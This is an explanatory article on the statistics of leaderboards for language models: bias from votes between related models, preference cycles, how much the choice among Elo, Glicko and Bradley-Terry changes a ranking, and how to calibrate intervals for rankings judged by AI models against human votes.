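Votes between related models are more one-sided than their scores imply. Bakshi and colleagues attribute this to near-copies sharing most of their strengths and quirks, which leaves voters to decide on the few details that differ. Between dissimilar models, voters' tastes matter more, which makes the result less predictable. In the 2025 votes, the effect was strongest for pairs with similarly worded answers, as expected if this explanation is right. The study can't rule out other causes, such as groups of voters who want different things.

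The intervals in the table come from resampling whole families of models, because results within a family may share peculiarities. Resampling pairs or voters gave narrower intervals. The 2025 data contain far fewer votes and provide weaker evidence for the effect, although the three multipliers together still differ significantly from 1.

The size of the effect also depends on how ties are counted, and is roughly half as large when each tie counts as half a win, as on Arena. On votes held out of the fit, Bakshi and colleagues found that ordinary scores made the odds between relatives about 9% too close to even, measured in log-odds. This is less than the multipliers suggest, partly because votes between relatives also help determine the ordinary scores.

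The error has little effect on the ranking, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. Correcting for related models changed ratings by an average of 2.2 Elo points, and none by more than 8. The error matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one.

### A narrow interval around the wrong value

Bakshi and colleagues simulated that decision with their fitted multipliers. A new version collected votes either against unrelated opponents or directly against its predecessor, and they estimated its win rate against the predecessor. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

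| Votes for the new version | Against other opponents | Directly against the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The error keeps falling as direct votes are added, but with indirect votes it levels off at about 2.5 percentage points. The remaining error is bias from assuming one score per model. The exact figure depends on the multipliers being right, and smaller multipliers would leave less bias.

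The ordinary interval does not reflect this bias, because its width depends on the number of votes and how evenly they split, not on whether any set of scores can reproduce them. Near an even score, a difference of 2.5 percentage points in win rate corresponds to about 17 Elo points. If an estimate is 17 points off on average, its 95% interval contains the true difference 92% of the time after 100 even battles, 66% after 1,000, and 0.2% after 10,000. The sandwich method would not help, because the best-fitting scores imply the wrong win rate.

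A poor fit can cause extra variation in the results. In the 2023–24 votes, the variance of individual pairs' results around the predictions was 1.71 times what independent votes should produce. If this extra variation were random, margins of error would need to be 31% wider. In the 2025 votes, the ratio was only 1.13, and margins would need to be 6% wider. Repeat voters, changes over time and a wrong model could all contribute, and the ratio does not distinguish between them.

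### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The mismatch is more serious when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, B wins 60% against C, and C wins 60% against A, with 1,000 decisive votes per pair. Each model wins half of its 2,000 votes, so the Bradley-Terry fit rates all three equally and predicts 50% for every pair. The 95% margin on each rating difference is ±18 points, while a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 70 points. With 100,000 votes per pair, the margin falls below ±2 points, but the fit still predicts 50% instead of 60%.

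The ranking then depends on how often each pair meets. If the site shows A against B ten times as often as the other two pairs, the fit puts A about 30 points above C and C about 30 above B, even though C beats A. If it shows B against C most often instead, B comes first. Giving every pair equal weight removes this dependence, but all three then tie, which still predicts none of the results.

Cycles also arise by chance. If three models are equally good and each pair has an odd number of decisive votes, the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. A cycle is therefore convincing only if all three pairs have clear leads.

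Arena's human votes contain little sign of strong cycles. Bakshi and colleagues tried models that give each system several numbers instead of one, which allows cycles. These models predicted held-out votes almost no better than the ordinary model, and did worse on pairs of systems that had not met in the fitting data. Cycles may be more common within particular topics, but they do not seem to be a major source of error in the overall ranking.

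### Different methods, different rankings

The choice of rating method also matters, particularly when some models have many more votes than others. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) compared four methods on two datasets. The first had 244,978 Arena battles among 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 battles for each model. The second had 2,858 comparisons among 11 models from their own tool, SLAM, with between 501 and 529 for each model.

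They fitted each method to three quarters of the data and tested its predictions on the rest. The F1 score combines the share of predicted wins that were correct with the share of actual wins that the method predicted, and a perfect score is 1. They also took all cases where A beat B and B beat C on most votes, and checked how often the ranking placed the three in that order:

| Method | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM |
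|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 68% | 53% |
| Glicko | 0.88 | 0.88 | 57% | 53% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.82 | 0.87 | 77% | 57% |
| Markov chain | 0.77 | 0.88 | 51% | 52% |

All four methods predicted about equally well when the numbers of comparisons were nearly equal. On the Arena data, where those numbers were uneven, Elo predicted best, while Bradley-Terry kept the most orderings. The correlation between the Glicko and Bradley-Terry rankings was 0.99 on SLAM but only 0.81 on Arena, so the choice of method considerably changed the Arena ranking from the same votes.

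Michigan Engineering's summary, *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, favours Glicko for uneven data because its results were the most consistent. Elo's high score depended on choosing K well, and Daynauth and colleagues found that Elo's predictions were very sensitive to K. The summary also warns that a Bradley-Terry fit could make a newer model look stronger than it is.

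The evidence for that warning is limited. A model with few votes is as likely to be underrated as overrated, unless people look only at newcomers that start near the top. The usual confidence interval also accounts for unequal vote counts. Using the formula for evenly matched models, the margin is about ±22 points for 954 battles and ±4 for 30,416.

The F1 scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-4-turbo won 12,288 battles and lost 3,979. A method that always predicted a win for it would have an F1 score of about 0.86 on single votes, but Daynauth and colleagues report 0.95 for Elo and 0.96 for Glicko. They therefore probably tested predictions of which model won most of a pair's held-out votes. Those predictions depend only on the order of the ratings, not on the size of the gaps between them. The study gives no margins of error for the scores, so it is unclear whether the difference between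 Elo and Glicko is due to chance.

### When the judge is a language model

AI judges introduce an error that collecting more verdicts will not reveal. On Arena-Hard, where every system faces the same fixed opponent, one judge gives Gemini 2.5 a win rate of 79.0% ± 2. Kargi and Salinas point out that another judge gives it 49.1% ± 2.5, which moves it from second place to eighth. In Elo terms, its 230-point lead over the fixed opponent becomes a 6-point deficit. The margins cover only the random variation in each judge's verdicts, and the difference between the judges is about nine times what that variation would explain.

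Kargi and Salinas measured how far ratings from AI judges are from those based on human votes. Eight AI judges each scored about 25,000 Arena battles among 55 models that also had human votes. A judge marked both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, then marked them again in the opposite order. The marks were converted to wins, losses and ties, and the ratings fitted to these results put the models in roughly the right order but were off by 28 to 63 points on average. Strong models were rated too high and weak ones too low.

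Much of the problem was that a 9–8 win counted the same as an 8–2 win. Kargi and Salinas therefore replaced each verdict with a probability based on the difference in marks. They used human votes to set how quickly the probability rose with that difference, leaving out the votes for the model whose rating they wanted to estimate. This reduced the average error across judges from 46 points to 18.

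The remaining disagreement with people still needs an interval. The bootstrap can't supply it, because resampling one judge's verdicts preserves that judge's preferences. The study uses conformal prediction instead, which learns from past errors how wide an interval has to be:

1. For each of 27 models with known human ratings, divide the error of the judge-based rating by its bootstrap standard error.
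2. Sort the 27 ratios by size and take the 26th smallest, which is the right one for 90% coverage. Call it q.
3. For a new model, the interval is its judge-based rating plus or minus q bootstrap standard errors.

If q is 5 and a new model's standard error is 8, the interval is ±40 points, compared with ±13 for the usual 90% interval. More verdicts from the same judge would reduce the standard error, but q would rise because the errors relative to human ratings would not shrink as fast.

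Kargi and Salinas tested the intervals on the other 28 models and repeated this with five random splits. Results for four of the eight judges show the range:

| Judge | 90% interval, full width, from wins and losses | Coverage | Full width, from probabilities | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 212 points | 90.0% | 74 points | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 261 | 95.0% | 78 | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 132 | 88.6% | 78 | 92.1% |
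| Gemma4-E4B | 235 | 90.0% | 143 | 96.4% |

Even the narrowest of these intervals extends about 37 points either way. A new model would get an interval of that width from about 240 decisive human votes in evenly matched battles. Thousands of automatic verdicts may therefore be only as informative as a few hundred human votes, although each verdict is much cheaper.

The coverage holds on average across models, and only if the new model resembles those used to set q. When Kargi and Salinas applied the old value of q to new data, coverage fell to 71.2% on a collection of newer models and to 82.4% on French data from Compar:IA. Recalculating q with human ratings from the new collections brought both figures back to about 94%. Intervals for AI-judged rankings therefore need a regular supply of human votes, even when the newest model has none.

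Using several judges helps only if the method allows for their differences. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives each judge its own multiplier. This has the same form as the multiplier for related models, but it measures how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad. A judge that votes almost at random gets a multiplier near zero and has little influence. In the paper's simulations, when all judges were pooled equally, the 95% intervals contained the true scores less and less often as comparisons accumulated. With the multipliers, coverage stayed close to 95%.

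They also applied the method to older Chatbot Arena conversations judged by ten language models. GPT-4 rose from third place to first, and the correlation with the human ranking increased from 0.970 to 0.996. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 were still virtually tied for first, with scores of 0.728 and 0.725, each with a margin of about 0.21.

The multipliers reflect how well a judge's verdicts fit the panel's combined ranking, not whether that ranking is right. If most judges prefer long answers, the panel's ranking will favor long answers too, and a judge without that preference may get a low weight. More verdicts would then narrow the interval around a biased estimate.
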